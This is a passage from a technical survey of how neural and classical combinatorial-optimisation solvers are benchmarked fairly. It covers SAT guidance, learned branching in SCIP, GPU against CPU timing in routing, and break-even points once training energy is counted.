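| 50 variables, unsatisfiable | 68 | 2.1–2.5 |
| 100 variables, unsatisfiable | 587 | 1.9–2.7 |
| 250 variables, unsatisfiable | 178,956 | 1.3–1.6 |

On the 50-variable satisfiable formulas, the network makes nearly all the decisions, so to save time, each call would have to take less than 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as a round of propagation. A network that passes messages over the whole formula four times cannot run that fast.

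The network is more likely to save time on larger formulas, because its running time grows only linearly with formula size while the number of decisions grows much faster. Kurin and colleagues found that using the network for just the first ten decisions shortened the search. Suppose that on the 250-variable satisfiable formulas those ten decisions reduced the total by only a factor of 1.1. They would save about 5,650 decisions, so each network call could take as long as 565 rounds of propagation without slowing the solver overall. In timed runs with ten calls, the guided solver was faster on both satisfiable and unsatisfiable 250-variable formulas, but Kurin and colleagues report no time savings on smaller ones.

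The formula favours the network in one respect, because it uses the same *P*(*t*) in both sums. On the 50-variable satisfiable formulas, each decision by the network led to 6.62 propagations on average, compared with 4.18 for MiniSat. The extra propagations are why the network needs fewer decisions, but they also add work to each decision. Taking both effects together, the network reduces the number of decisions by 56 to 63 per cent but the number of propagations by only about 30 to 42 per cent.

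*S* can also fall below 1. When it does, faster inference cannot help, and counting decisions is enough to reject the network. When Kurin and colleagues used the same network on graph colouring formulas, it reduced the number of decisions by a factor of 1.51 on the smallest graphs. On the largest, the factor was 0.67, so the guided solver needed about one and a half times as many decisions as MiniSat alone.

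### Smaller trees, longer runs

In *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) trained a graph neural network (GNN) to imitate strong branching. They ran strong branching on thousands of generated instances and recorded 100,000 of its decisions. The network learned from these to pick the same variable without solving the extra linear programs that strong branching requires. Its input graph has a node for each variable and each constraint, and the network passes messages between the two kinds of node once in each direction.

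They tested it inside SCIP on four kinds of problem. Set covering asks for the cheapest collection of sets that together contain every item, and a combinatorial auction asks which non-overlapping bids bring in the most money. Facility location asks which depots to open and which customers each should serve. The fourth is maximum independent set. There were 20 instances of each kind and size, and every rule ran on each instance with five random seeds. These are the results on the smallest instances:

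| Problem | Strong branching | SCIP's default | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 17 nodes, 17.3 s | 54 nodes, 9.0 s | 134 nodes, 6.6 s |
| Combinatorial auctions | 6 nodes, 4.1 s | 10 nodes, 2.7 s | 70 nodes, 1.9 s |
| Facility location | 14 nodes, 30.4 s | 22 nodes, 26.6 s | 107 nodes, 22.1 s |
| Independent set | 7 nodes, 23.6 s | 20 nodes, 8.8 s | 43 nodes, 6.4 s |

On all four problems, ranking the three rules by nodes gives the opposite order to ranking them by seconds. Anyone who wants an instance solved should go by seconds. A node count is useful only for judging the rules' decisions.

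Gasse and colleagues considered both tree size and time per decision when they designed their network. In early experiments, larger networks gave slightly smaller trees but took longer per decision, which made the solver slower on average. If they had chosen the design by node count, they would have ended up with a slower solver.

On the largest set covering instances, the network also used fewer nodes than the default rule, about 30,000 against 47,000. It solved 70 of the 100 runs within an hour, against 65 for the default rule, and its average time was 11 per cent lower. The saving in nodes was more than a third, much larger than the saving in time, but the two figures cover different sets of instances because the time includes unsolved runs and the node count leaves them out.

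### The same tree without a graphics processor

Gasse and colleagues ran the network on a graphics processor, while integer-programming solvers run on ordinary processors. Gupta, Gasse and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Models for Learning to Branch*, tested the same network on both. It makes the same decisions on either, so the trees are the same and only the seconds change. Here are the average times in seconds on medium-sized instances, with a limit of 45 minutes:

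| Problem | SCIP's default | Network, CPU | Network, GPU | Hybrid, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 214 | 210 | 150 | 136 |
| Set covering | 95 | 242 | 54 | 64 |
| Combinatorial auctions | 26 | 22 | 12 | 16 |
| Independent set | 173 | 625 | 64 | 131 |

On set covering, the network needed 1,013 nodes and the default rule 1,129, so counting only nodes would give the network a 10 per cent advantage. The network was 43 per cent faster than the default rule with a graphics processor, but took more than two and a half times as long without one.

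The hybrid in the last column is Gupta and colleagues' remedy. It runs the GNN once, at the root of the tree, and keeps what the GNN computed about each variable. At every later node, a much smaller network combines this with a few quickly computed measurements of the current subproblem. On set covering, the hybrid needed 1,131 nodes, slightly more than the full network, but without a graphics processor it took about a quarter of the time. It beat the default rule on all four kinds of medium-sized instance, but on the largest auctions the default rule was slightly faster, at 211 seconds against 217.

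### Work that a node count leaves out

Node counts can mislead even when no network is involved. When strong branching tries out a binary variable x, it sometimes finds that one of the two linear programs has no solution. Berthold's lecture slides *Branching* (2024) describe how solvers use this. If x = 0 is impossible, the solver fixes x at 1 and continues at the same node. If both values are impossible, it discards the node. The tree is smaller, but only because the solver did the work of the missing nodes inside the branching rule. A rule without trial runs would have to split on x, create two children and then discover that one is impossible.

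Gamrath and Schubert (2018), in *Measuring the impact of branching rules for mixed-integer programming*, proposed a measure that separates the nodes saved by better decisions from the nodes saved by such side effects. Their "fair node number" adds back the nodes saved by side effects. The count goes up by two each time a trial run fixes a variable or discards a node, because either one replaces a split into two children. Suppose strong branching finishes an instance with 41 nodes, after fixing a variable 15 times and discarding a node 5 times. Its fair node number is 41 + 2 × 20 = 81. A rule that needs 71 nodes and has no side effects has a fair node number of 71, so it made better decisions even though its plain node count is much higher.

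The effect can be large. *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis, 2026) repeated the set-up of Gasse and colleagues with the same instance generators and sizes, but switched off the side effects of strong branching. The table gives the node counts on the smallest instances, with the 2019 figure before the 2026 one.

| Problem | Strong branching | SCIP's default | Network |
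|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 17 → 123 | 54 → 55 | 134 → 137 |
| Combinatorial auctions | 6 → 61 | 10 → 11 | 70 → 71 |
| Facility location | 14 → 86 | 22 → 25 | 107 → 107 |
| Independent set | 7 → 44 | 20 → 19 | 43 → 44 |

The two studies use different instances and versions of SCIP, but the node counts for the default rule and the network hardly changed, so side effects are the likely reason that the count for strong branching rose by a factor of six to ten. In the 2019 figures, the network needs six to twelve times as many nodes as strong branching, the rule it was trained to imitate, and so seems to imitate it poorly. In the 2026 figures, it needs at most a quarter more.

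The default rule now has fewer nodes than strong branching, which it is supposed to approximate in less time, only because it still benefits from the side effects of the strong branching it does. In SCIP's source code, the default rule may spend half as many simplex iterations (the basic steps of solving a linear program) on strong branching as the solver spends on its ordinary linear programs, plus another 100,000. On a small instance, the extra 100,000 probably means there is almost no limit. Bayramoğlu and colleagues therefore compare SCIP's default with the learned rules only on time, not on node counts.

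Timeouts distort node counts too, because an unfinished run has no final count. Gupta and colleagues averaged only over the instances that every rule solved. On independent set, this makes the default rule appear to need 603 nodes for small instances and only 205 for medium ones, because strong branching, the slowest rule, finished just 20 of the 60 medium runs and the average leaves out the rest. A faster computer would have let strong branching finish more of them and raised every rule's average, so even this count depends on the hardware. Bayramoğlu and colleagues instead substitute a value for unfinished runs. On the largest set covering instances, they list 126,884 nodes for the GNN on a CPU and 59,478 on a graphics processor, although it builds the same tree on both. The gap must come from the unfinished runs, since 19 of 100 runs finished on the CPU and 63 on the graphics processor.

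A network that copies strong branching perfectly also makes the same mistakes. *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut* (2026) constructs integer programs from *k* blocks of variables, where strong branching doubles the number of open nodes with each block. The resulting tree has at least 6 × 2ᵏ − 5 nodes, or 6,139 for ten blocks, and is exponentially larger than the smallest possible tree. These instances are artificial, but they rule out any general guarantee that a network that imitates strong branching more closely will produce smaller trees.

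### Worse decisions, faster solver

Bayramoğlu and colleagues went further than Gupta and colleagues and dropped the neural network. Their rule scores each variable with a formula made of simple measurements, their squares and their pairwise products. Training sets many coefficients to zero and leaves 1,300 to 2,000, compared with 64,000 parameters in the GNN. On set covering, the formula picks the same variable as strong branching 57.8 per cent of the time, and the GNN does so 62.4 per cent of the time.

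On medium-sized set covering instances, the formula needed 2,337 nodes and 40 seconds on a CPU. The GNN needed 1,932 nodes and took 48 seconds with a graphics processor or 125 without one. SCIP's default took 60 seconds. The formula therefore makes worse decisions and builds a tree a fifth larger, but it takes about 17 milliseconds per node, against 25 for the GNN with a graphics processor. Some of this speed difference may come from the code, because the formula runs through SCIP's own C interface and the GNN through two further software libraries.

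The same study has a case where node counts are the better guide. To test whether the squares and products help, Bayramoğlu and colleagues trained a version without them, which needed 3,087 nodes and 49 seconds on the same instances. Both versions run in the same code and take about the same time per node (16 and 17 milliseconds), so the difference in nodes reflects the quality of the decisions and leads to an almost proportional difference in time. As with step limits, comparing counts is safe when each node or step takes about the same time in both methods.

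### One call before the search

Recent work on satisfiability uses the simplest form of Gupta's hybrid, calling the network only once, before the search. NeuroBack (2024), which predicts a starting value for each variable, is one of the few learned methods that have made a leading exact solver faster on large industrial formulas. In *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers*, Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026) predict which variables the solver should branch on first. They write the predicted order into the activity counters of MiniSat and CaDiCaL, and the solver then runs as usual and updates the counters itself.

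Eriksson and colleagues trained on random formulas with 20 to 40 variables and tested on formulas with up to 250. For formulas with up to 200 variables, the predicted order often cut propagations substantially, sometimes by more than half. They then timed the network on a CPU and found that it starts to save more time than it uses at roughly 150 variables.

The threshold is so sharp because CaDiCaL's solving time grows much faster than the formula. In their timings, it took a median of 0.7 milliseconds with 100 variables, 16 milliseconds with 150, and 980 milliseconds with 250. If guidance halved these times, the network would have to run in under 0.35, 8 and 490 milliseconds respectively to save time overall. A network whose running time grows in proportion to the formula is too slow for the smallest formulas and easily fast enough for the largest.

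The network's benefit shrinks as formulas grow and its share of the running time becomes negligible. In a preliminary experiment, Eriksson and colleagues forced CaDiCaL to begin with each of 50 randomly chosen variables, and ran it 1,000 times for each. Starting with the best variable made the solver 63 per cent faster than starting with the median one on formulas with 150 variables, 13 per cent faster at 200 and 5.6 per cent faster at 250. The network's gains shrink in the same way, so on random formulas it is clearly useful only from about 150 variables to somewhere above 200. On a graphics processor, the range would extend down to formulas that CaDiCaL already solves in a few milliseconds. *Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning* put the break-even point for its guided MiniSat at about 60 variables, so the threshold depends on the solver, network and hardware.

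Most of these results are measured in propagations, which Eriksson and colleagues chose because they are proportional to solving time and do not depend on the machine. Propagations approximate seconds better than decisions do, because they include the extra work that a productive decision triggers. But neither propagations nor the solvers' own deterministic ticks include the time spent running the network, so the separate timing experiment was necessary.

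On harder formulas, the choice of unit hardly matters. On a mixture of random, combinatorial and pseudo-industrial formulas, CaDiCaL needed 10 to 20 per cent fewer propagations with the best predicted orders, but only on formulas that took fewer than about 100,000 propagations. On the main track of the 2024 SAT Competition, the predicted order made no significant difference to the solving time of either solver. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the solver's own updates soon overwrite the order, and that large formulas are harder to predict. They tested the first explanation by adding the predicted order back into MiniSat's counters at every restart, but MiniSat did best on the larger formulas without these additions. This does not refute the explanation, because each addition also damages the counters MiniSat has built up from its own contradictions.

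## How can a network on a graphics processor be compared with a heuristic on a CPU?

Classical heuristics usually run on a CPU, which has relatively few fast cores. Networks usually run on a graphics processor, which has thousands of slower arithmetic units that apply the same operation to different numbers at once. A single small instance uses only a few of those units. Researchers therefore batch instances, stacking hundreds or thousands of them into one array that the processor works on all at once.

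### One instance or a thousand

Latency is the time from giving a solver one instance to receiving its answer, and throughput is the number of instances the solver finishes per second. For a heuristic that handles one instance after another on one thread, throughput is the reciprocal of latency, so a latency of 0.1 seconds means a throughput of 10 instances per second. This relationship does not hold when a solver processes instances in batches.

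In this invented example, a network needs 0.5 seconds per batch plus 1.5 milliseconds per instance, and a batch can hold up to 1,000 instances. A heuristic needs 0.1 seconds per instance on one thread.

| Instances | Network | Heuristic, 1 thread | Heuristic, 32 threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| 1,000 | 2 s | 100 s | 3.2 s |

For one instance, the heuristic is five times as fast as the network. For a thousand instances, the network is 50 times as fast as the heuristic on one thread, but only 1.6 times as fast as 32 copies of the heuristic on 32 threads. The network becomes faster than the single thread at six instances and faster than the 32 threads at roughly 300.

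A network that solves a batch of 1,000 instances in 2 seconds averages 2 milliseconds per instance, but every instance waits the full 2 seconds, four times as long as it would take alone. Batching can't shorten the wait because much of the network's work is sequential. A network that builds a tour city by city has to choose the 40th city before the 41st, however many other tours it builds at the same time.

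Latency matters to a dispatcher who has one instance to solve because a van has just broken down, while throughput matters to a company that wants to price 100,000 possible delivery plans overnight.

### Total time for 10,000 instances

Routing papers mostly report throughput, as the total time for a large test set. An influential example is *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018), which introduced a network that builds a tour one city at a time. Kool and colleagues timed the network on 10,000 random instances using one graphics processor, and ran the classical solvers on a machine with 32 virtual CPUs, 32 instances at a time. With 100 cities, the network took 6 seconds and its tours were about 4.5 per cent longer than the shortest possible. The exact solver Concorde took 3 minutes, and the tour improver LKH3 took 21 minutes. Kool and colleagues warned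 that such times can vary by two orders of magnitude with the hardware and the programming language.

Later papers repeated the test with the same number of instances and cities. *POMO* (2020) introduced a network of the same name, which builds a tour from every possible starting city and keeps the shortest. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Leader Reward for POMO-Based Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, improved its training. The classical times in the three papers are far apart:

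| Year of paper | Concorde | LKH3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 min | 21 min |
| 2020 | 1 h | 25 min |
| 2024 | 82 min | 8 h |

The number of threads probably explains most of this. Three minutes on 32 threads is 96 minutes of thread time, and 21 minutes is about 11 hours. The hour, the 82 minutes and the 8 hours are therefore roughly what single-thread runs would take. (Two virtual CPUs usually share one core, so a thread that has a core to itself is faster.)

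The 2020 row seems to mix the two conventions. *POMO* reports its own runs of Concorde but copies the times of the other classical solvers from Kool and colleagues and one other paper. As a result, LKH3 appears more than twice as fast as Concorde, although it took about six or seven times as long as Concorde in the other two papers. The mixture also makes the networks look faster relative to Concorde. In 2018, the network of Kool and colleagues was 30 times as fast as Concorde. In the 2020 table, a retrained copy of it was 1,800 times as fast, taking 2 seconds to Concorde's hour.

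An earlier version of the same paper contained a larger error, which a footnote now corrects. For L2I, a learned method that improves vehicle routes step by step, it listed the time for one instance among totals for 10,000 instances. The corrected total for problems with 100 customers is 4,000 hours, or 24 minutes per instance.

Papers still commonly list CPU and graphics processor times in the same column. *GAMA* (2025) lists 59 seconds for the classical heuristic HGS and 7 seconds for the learned solver POMO on vehicle routing with 100 customers, using a server with two 64-core CPUs and two graphics processors. To rank the two by speed, a reader needs to know how many instances each time covers and how many of the 128 cores HGS used.

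In *Routing Arena*, a benchmark for vehicle routing, Thyssens, Falkner and colleagues (2023) object that the total time for a set of instances mainly measures how well a program spreads them over its hardware. The total also doesn't show when a local search found its final solution. Many classical solvers run for a preset number of iterations, and on easy instances they often find their best solution within milliseconds and then keep searching. When Thyssens and colleagues gave each of 128 instances with 100 customers its own budget of 120 seconds, the classical solver HGS had an average gap of 0.006 per cent, and the best learned solver had 0.22 per cent.

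### Thirty-two threads against full batches

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?*, point out that earlier comparisons had generally run the classical solvers on a single thread (Kool and colleagues were an exception). They ran theirs on 32 threads of a server CPU, one instance per thread, and adjusted the networks' batches to fill the memory of the graphics processor. They also recorded the electricity each solver used. These are the results for 10,000 random instances with 100 cities:

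| Solver | Gap | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 0.36% | 13 s | 2.6 kJ |
| POMO, 8 copies | 0.13% | 88 s | 25.9 kJ |
| NeuroLKH | 0.0004% | 75 s | 9.8 kJ |
| LKH | 0.004% | 314 s | 12.9 kJ |
| EAX | 0% | 598 s | 35.1 kJ |
| DACT | 0.66% | 6,142 s | 1,269 kJ |

(In the second row, POMO also solves rotated and mirrored copies of each instance and keeps the best tour. EAX is a classical genetic algorithm, and DACT is a learned local search.)

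Liu and colleagues conclude that classical solvers still find much better tours, and that networks may be attractive mainly because they are efficient on small instances. They report that networks such as POMO usually use at most a tenth of the resources a classical solver needs to reach the same quality. Their figures for plain POMO on 50 cities support this. POMO took 2.6 seconds and 0.3 kilojoules, while LKH, stopped as soon as it matched POMO's quality, took 259 seconds and 9.6 kilojoules.

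For 100 cities the claim mostly fails. There, LKH stopped at POMO's quality took 263 seconds and 10.7 kilojoules. Plain POMO needed a twentieth of that time but a quarter of the energy. POMO with eight copies needed a third of the time and 2.4 times the energy. Even LKH's full run used half as much energy as POMO with eight copies, and its gap was about a thirtieth as large. NeuroLKH, which combines a network with LKH's search, beat POMO with eight copies on all three measures. Liu and colleagues did not run POMO on 500 cities or more because it scales poorly. (The energy figures cover solving only and leave out training.)

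LKH may be even faster on small instances than these figures show. Its total time rose by only 8 per cent between 50 and 100 cities, but almost tripled between 500 and 1,000. Stopping it early on 100-city instances saved only a sixth of the time. The machine drew about 41 watts during the 100-city run and 119 watts during the 500-city run. These results fit a fixed start-up delay for each instance, during which most cores have little to do. If that is the cause, much of POMO's lead over LKH on small instances comes from overhead that a programmer could remove.

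A learned solver can be slow even on a graphics processor. DACT, for example, calls its network again after every change to the tour, and it took 20 times as long as LKH and used about 100 times the energy.

Liu and colleagues say they could not remove the effect of programming language, since the networks run in Python and the classical solvers in compiled languages or Java. They call how to avoid this effect an open question. It is probably modest for POMO but could be larger for DACT, which alternates between running the network and making many small changes to the tour.

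### Converting one processor's time into another's

Accorsi and colleagues agree that a program in production should use the best hardware available. For experiments, they recommend running every solver on a single CPU thread, which removes one difference between them. The drawback is that each network then runs on hardware that nobody would choose for it. The choice of hardware can change which solver wins. On set covering, the branching network of Gasse and colleagues beat SCIP's default rule with a graphics processor and lost to it without one.

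If running everything twice would take too long, Accorsi and colleagues suggest publishing enough to estimate the single-thread time. Let *T* be the solver's total time, *f* the share of it that the network spends on the graphics processor, and *g* the factor by which that processor speeds up the network compared with one CPU thread. Everything else already runs on a single thread, so

$$T_{\text{CPU}} = (1 - f)\,T + f\,g\,T$$

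If a solver takes 10 seconds, 8 of them in the network, and the network runs 50 times faster on the graphics processor than on one CPU thread, the solver would need about 2 + 8 × 50 = 402 seconds on one thread.

The estimate is only as accurate as *g*, which depends on the batch size. If the graphics processor runs the network 5 times as fast as the CPU thread on a single instance and 200 times as fast on a batch of 1,000, the formula gives 42 seconds with the first value and 1,602 seconds with the second. A researcher who measures *g* on one batch size and *T* on another gets an estimate that applies to neither. The formula also assumes that the designers would have built the same network for a CPU, but Gupta and colleagues, who designed theirs for a CPU, built a much smaller one.

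Another suggestion is to report roughly how many CPU cores would match the graphics processor. This is easier to picture, but it also depends on batch size and assumes the solver can keep all those cores busy.

The CPU ratings in the earlier example (2,277 and 594, a ratio of 3.83) come from PassMark, which publishes processor benchmarks. A search that spends its time waiting for main memory may speed up by a factor of much less than 3.83 on the faster processor. A single-thread rating also doesn't measure how fast a solver runs on 32 threads or a graphics processor.

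Thyssens and colleagues tried to extend the method to graphics processors. They adjust each solver's time budget to the rating *s* of its machine:

$$\tilde{T}_{\max} = T_{\max}\,\frac{s_{\text{base}}}{s}$$

For single-thread programs the reference rating is 2,000, so a solver with a 240-second budget on a processor rated 2,277 must stop after 211 seconds. For networks, *s* combines the CPU's rating with the average of PassMark's 3D and 2D ratings for the graphics card. Those ratings measure how fast a card draws images, but running a network requires fast matrix arithmetic and enough memory for its batches.

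Thyssens and colleagues call the scheme "not yet optimal" and use separate reference machines for CPU programs and for networks, so an adjusted second for HGS is not the same as an adjusted second for POMO. The correction can also change results a lot. NLNS, a learned search, had a gap of 188 per cent on the 100-customer instances, which Thyssens and colleagues attribute partly to its heavy use of hardware, because this shrank its adjusted time budget. If the rating overstates how much that hardware speeds up a network, part of the gap comes from the formula.

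Comparing energy use avoids the problem of ratings, because a joule is the same on both kinds of processor. But it leaves out the price of the hardware and counts the power that idle cores draw, which LKH's energy figure probably included.

### Classical search on a graphics processor

All these corrections either run the network on a CPU or estimate its speed there. Researchers can also write the classical search for a graphics processor. Accorsi and colleagues cite a procedure from exact vehicle routing solvers that runs up to 40 times as fast on a graphics processor as on a CPU.

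In *Revisiting Sampling for Combinatorial Optimization* (2023), Sun, Goshvadi and colleagues adapted simulated annealing to graphics processors. Simulated annealing accepts worsening moves less and less often as a "temperature" falls. The ordinary version tests one change at a time, which leaves a graphics processor almost idle. Their version evaluates every possible single change at once and involves no training.

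For maximum independent set, let *x*ᵢ be 1 if vertex *i* is in the set and 0 otherwise. The method minimises an "energy", which is the number of edges inside the set times a penalty λ, minus the number of vertices in the set. If *n*ᵢ is the number of *i*'s neighbours in the set, switching vertex *i* in or out changes the energy by

$$\Delta_i = (1 - 2x_i)(\lambda n_i - 1)$$

With λ = 2, adding a vertex with no neighbours in the set changes the energy by −1, an improvement, and adding one with a single neighbour there changes it by +1. The program gets all the neighbour counts *n*ᵢ by multiplying the graph's adjacency matrix by the vector *x* once, which suits a graphics processor. For problems without a simple formula like this, the gradient of the energy approximates the changes. The program then picks a group of variables at random, favouring those that would lower the energy if changed,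 changes them all at once, and accepts or rejects the whole group. It adjusts the size of the groups so that it accepts about 57 per cent of them.

Sun and colleagues compared this sampler with networks and with KaMIS, a leading classical solver for independent sets. The table gives the average size of the sets found and the total time for 128 smaller and 16 larger random graphs.

| Method | 700–800 vertices | 9,000–11,000 vertices |
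|---|---|---|
| KaMIS | 44.87 in 52 min | 381.3 in 7.6 h |
| Best network | 42.06 in 12 min | 345.9 in 7.6 min |
| Sampler, fewer steps | 44.77 in 1.4 min | 377.5 in 9.4 min |
| Sampler, more steps | 45.15 in 5.6 min | 384.2 in 1.25 h |

The best networks fall 6 and 9 per cent short of KaMIS. The untrained sampler comes within 1 per cent of KaMIS with fewer steps and beats it with more. The hardware comparison between the sampler and the networks is fair because they all ran on the same type of graphics processor.

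The comparison with KaMIS is weaker. Sun and colleagues copied the times of all the other methods from the paper that introduced the learned solver DIMES, because the graphs and the type of graphics processor were the same. But KaMIS runs on a CPU. If it solved the 128 smaller graphs one after another on one core, 32 copies on 32 cores would need about 1.6 minutes, close to the sampler's shorter run.

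On the travelling salesman problem, the sampler had gaps of 0.54 per cent for 500 cities in 7 minutes, 0.91 per cent for 1,000 in 8 minutes and 3.14 per cent for 10,000 in an hour. The best learned results in the same table were 1.76, 2.46 and 3.19 per cent, and took between two and five hours. A faster network, ATT-GCN, reached 2.54 per cent for 500 cities in 2 minutes and 3.22 per cent for 1,000 in 4 minutes. The sampler's 10,000-city run took an hour on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer card, and 27 minutes on a V100, a data-centre processor.

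Sun and colleagues concede that no general-purpose method, including theirs, can yet compete with specialised solvers on this problem. The copied times obscure this. The table lists LKH-3 at 2.6 hours for 1,000 cities, but Xia and colleagues found that it needed only 3.3 minutes on a CPU to reach a gap of about 0.09 per cent on instances of that size.

The sampler's success comes from its new algorithm as well as the hardware. Sun and colleagues found that it needed about a hundredth as many steps as ordinary simulated annealing to reach similar quality. But each step takes far more computation, so the sampler would not be a hundred times faster on a CPU.

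Several later papers build on this idea. *Reheated Gradient-Based Discrete Sampling for Combinatorial Optimization* identifies a weakness it calls "wandering in contours", where the sampler spends a long time visiting new solutions of almost the same quality. Its method raises the temperature again to escape. *Regularized Langevin Dynamics for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) develops both a simulated annealing solver and a neural solver, and *Solving Integer Linear Programming with Parallel Tempering* (2026) applies sampling to integer programs. Parallel tempering runs many copies of a search at different temperatures and lets them swap solutions, so it also suits parallel hardware.

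### When parallelism is a real advantage

Ba and colleagues name parallel computation on graphics processors as one of the two main advantages of neural routing solvers, along with less manual design. The advantage from graphics processors comes partly from the algorithm, so not all of it should be treated as an implementation confound. LKH improves a tour through a long chain of moves, each of which depends on the one before, so even careful programming could not make it keep thousands of arithmetic units busy on one small instance. A network can keep them busy, but a test on one CPU thread does not show this.

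Parallel hardware can also help with a single instance, by improving the answer instead of shortening the wait. POMO shows this on 100 cities:

| Tours built per instance | Gap | Time for 10,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07% | 2 s |
| 100 | 0.46% | 11 s |
| 800 | 0.14% | 1 min |

The total time grows because the processor is already full. A user with one instance could build all 800 tours in a single batch and would probably wait little longer than for one tour.

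Training can exploit this too. Wang and colleagues gave extra reward to the best of the tours that POMO builds for an instance, and made this preference as strong as possible in a last phase of training. That phase raised the gap of a single tour from 2.13 to 8.52 per cent but improved the best of many, and they report cutting POMO's gap on 100 cities by a factor of more than 100. On a machine that could build only one tour per instance, the model without this last phase would be the better choice. Restricting the model to one CPU thread would therefore test it under conditions it was not trained for.

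The speed advantage of a graphics processor only helps users who have one and enough parallel work for it, and its size depends on the hardware given to the classical solver. Running LKH on one thread of a 32-thread machine understates its speed by up to a factor of 32. A fairer comparison gives both solvers hardware of similar price or energy use.

To show that learning helps, a network on a graphics processor must beat not only CPU heuristics but also untrained methods that run on the same processor, such as the sampler of Sun and colleagues. *Demonstrating Real Advantage of Machine-Learning-Enhanced Monte Carlo for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) makes a related comparison. It reports no earlier evidence that samplers assisted by machine learning were effective on hard optimisation problems, so it benchmarks such a sampler against classical sampling methods and reports that the learned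 part brings a real advantage.

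## Should training and tuning count against the budget?

Timeouts and step limits start counting when the solver receives an instance, so they leave out the hours or days of computing used to train a learned solver. They may also leave out time used to tune a classical solver. Researchers usually set parameters such as WalkSAT's probability of a random move or the cooling rate of simulated annealing by running the solver many times on practice instances. Nath and Kuhnle tuned WalkSAT and Xia and colleagues tuned SoftDist, but neither study counted the tuning against the solver's budget.

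Training and tuning should count against the budget when the user has to repeat them. A company that downloads a network already trained on its kind of instance does no training, so there is none to count. If its instances are larger or follow a different pattern, it may have to train a new network, and that training should count, as the tuning runs of a classical solver would. The years researchers spent inventing either method should not count, because no user has to repeat them.

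### The break-even formula

Suppose a learned solver costs *D* to train and *e_L* per instance, while a classical solver costs *e_C* per instance and needs no preparation. After *N* instances the learned solver has cost *D* + *N e_L* and the classical one *N e_C*. The two totals are equal at

$$N^* = \frac{D}{e_C - e_L}$$

which is the training cost divided by the saving per instance. The costs can be in seconds, joules or money, provided that all three use the same unit. If the learned solver costs as much per instance as the classical one, or more, no number of instances repays the training.

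*EnerGNN* (2026) introduces a learned method for constrained optimisation problems. Preparing it for a knapsack problem took 18.1 hours, 14.7 of which were spent running a classical solver to produce training examples. The method saved as much time as its preparation had taken after about 125 instances, which implies a saving of almost nine minutes on each. On a combinatorial auction benchmark, it could not make up the preparation time because Gurobi was already faster on the original problem.

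If the classical solver needs tuning at a cost of *D_C*, the formula becomes

$$N^* = \frac{D_L - D_C}{e_C - e_L}$$

Tuning affects the break-even point in two ways, because it adds to the classical solver's total time and lowers *e_C*. Suppose training takes 60 hours and the network then needs 10 seconds per instance. The classical solver needs 100 seconds with its default settings and 50 seconds after 20 hours of tuning. Against the default settings, the network breaks even after 2,400 instances. Against the tuned solver, it breaks even after 3,600 instances if the tuning time counts and 5,400 if it doesn't. A paper that compares a trained network with an untuned heuristic therefore understates how many instances the network needs to break even.

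### Vehicle routing with 50 customers

In *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers*, Afifi (2026) applied the formula to the capacitated vehicle routing problem and measured all resource use as energy, in joules. Afifi also required both solvers to meet the same quality standard. In the main examples, the average gap and the 95th-percentile gap both had to be under 5 per cent, with a margin for statistical error. The gaps were measured against the best of three long heuristic runs.

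The network is of the POMO type and trained on 4 million random instances with 50 customers. On a workstation with one graphics processor, training took 5.4 hours and 4.62 megajoules (MJ), or about 1.3 kilowatt-hours. The network builds 400 solutions per instance (50 starting customers on each of eight rotated or mirrored copies), which takes 6.60 joules (J) in batches of 64. The opponent was HGS, short for hybrid genetic search, which ran on 16 instances at a time with 10 seconds for each and used 40.69 J per instance. The break-even point is

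$$N^* = \frac{4{,}620{,}000}{40.69 - 6.60} \approx 135{,}500$$

or 135,464 with the unrounded measurements. A service that solves 10,000 such problems a day would recover the energy in two weeks, and a depot that solves one a day would need about 370 years.

But HGS needs far less than the 10-second limit to meet a 5 per cent requirement. In 10 seconds it matched the best known solutions almost exactly, while the network's routes were 1.78 per cent longer on average. Afifi therefore also ran HGS with a limit of 10 iterations, which still meets the requirement.

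| Solver, 50 customers | Energy per instance | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| HGS, 10 seconds | 40.69 J | 0.00% |
| Network | 6.60 J | 1.78% |
| HGS, 10 iterations | 0.184 J | 1.96% |

Even without counting training, the network now uses 36 times as much energy per instance as the short HGS run, so it never breaks even. Training it took as much energy as about 25 million short runs. Of the network settings that met the requirement on the workstation, the one that used the least energy took 1.59 J, still almost nine times as much as the short run.

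Afifi regards the two results as answers to separate questions, one about replacing an existing 10-second service and the other about which solver uses the least energy. The distinction is fair, but an operator who runs HGS for 10 seconds and would accept routes 5 per cent too long could save more energy by changing one setting than by training a network.

Afifi also tuned the iteration limit, trying 28 settings of HGS on 256 practice instances and then testing the chosen limit on 512 others. One pass over the practice instances with the 10-second limit and 16 processes takes about 10 kJ. If every setting used that much, the search would take about 0.3 MJ, or 6 per cent of the network's training energy, so counting it would not change the result.

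### Batch size, precision and tolerance

Running the network with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers cut its energy per instance by more than half, and the routes were still good enough. The table shows how this changed the break-even point against HGS with the 10-second limit, using batches of 64.

| Machine and problem | Network | HGS, 10 seconds | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation, 50 customers, 32-bit | 6.60 J | 40.69 J | 135,000 |
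| Workstation, 50 customers, 16-bit | 2.52 J | 40.69 J | 121,000 |
| Workstation, 100 customers, 32-bit | 45.52 J | 40.74 J | never |
| Workstation, 100 customers, 16-bit | 14.09 J | 40.74 J | 1,053,000 |
| Server, 50 customers, 32-bit | 5.05 J | 169.03 J | 23,200 |

With 50 customers, the network already used much less energy than HGS, so reducing its energy use further hardly changed the saving. With 100 customers, the two used similar amounts, and whether the network could ever save enough energy to offset its training depended on the number format.

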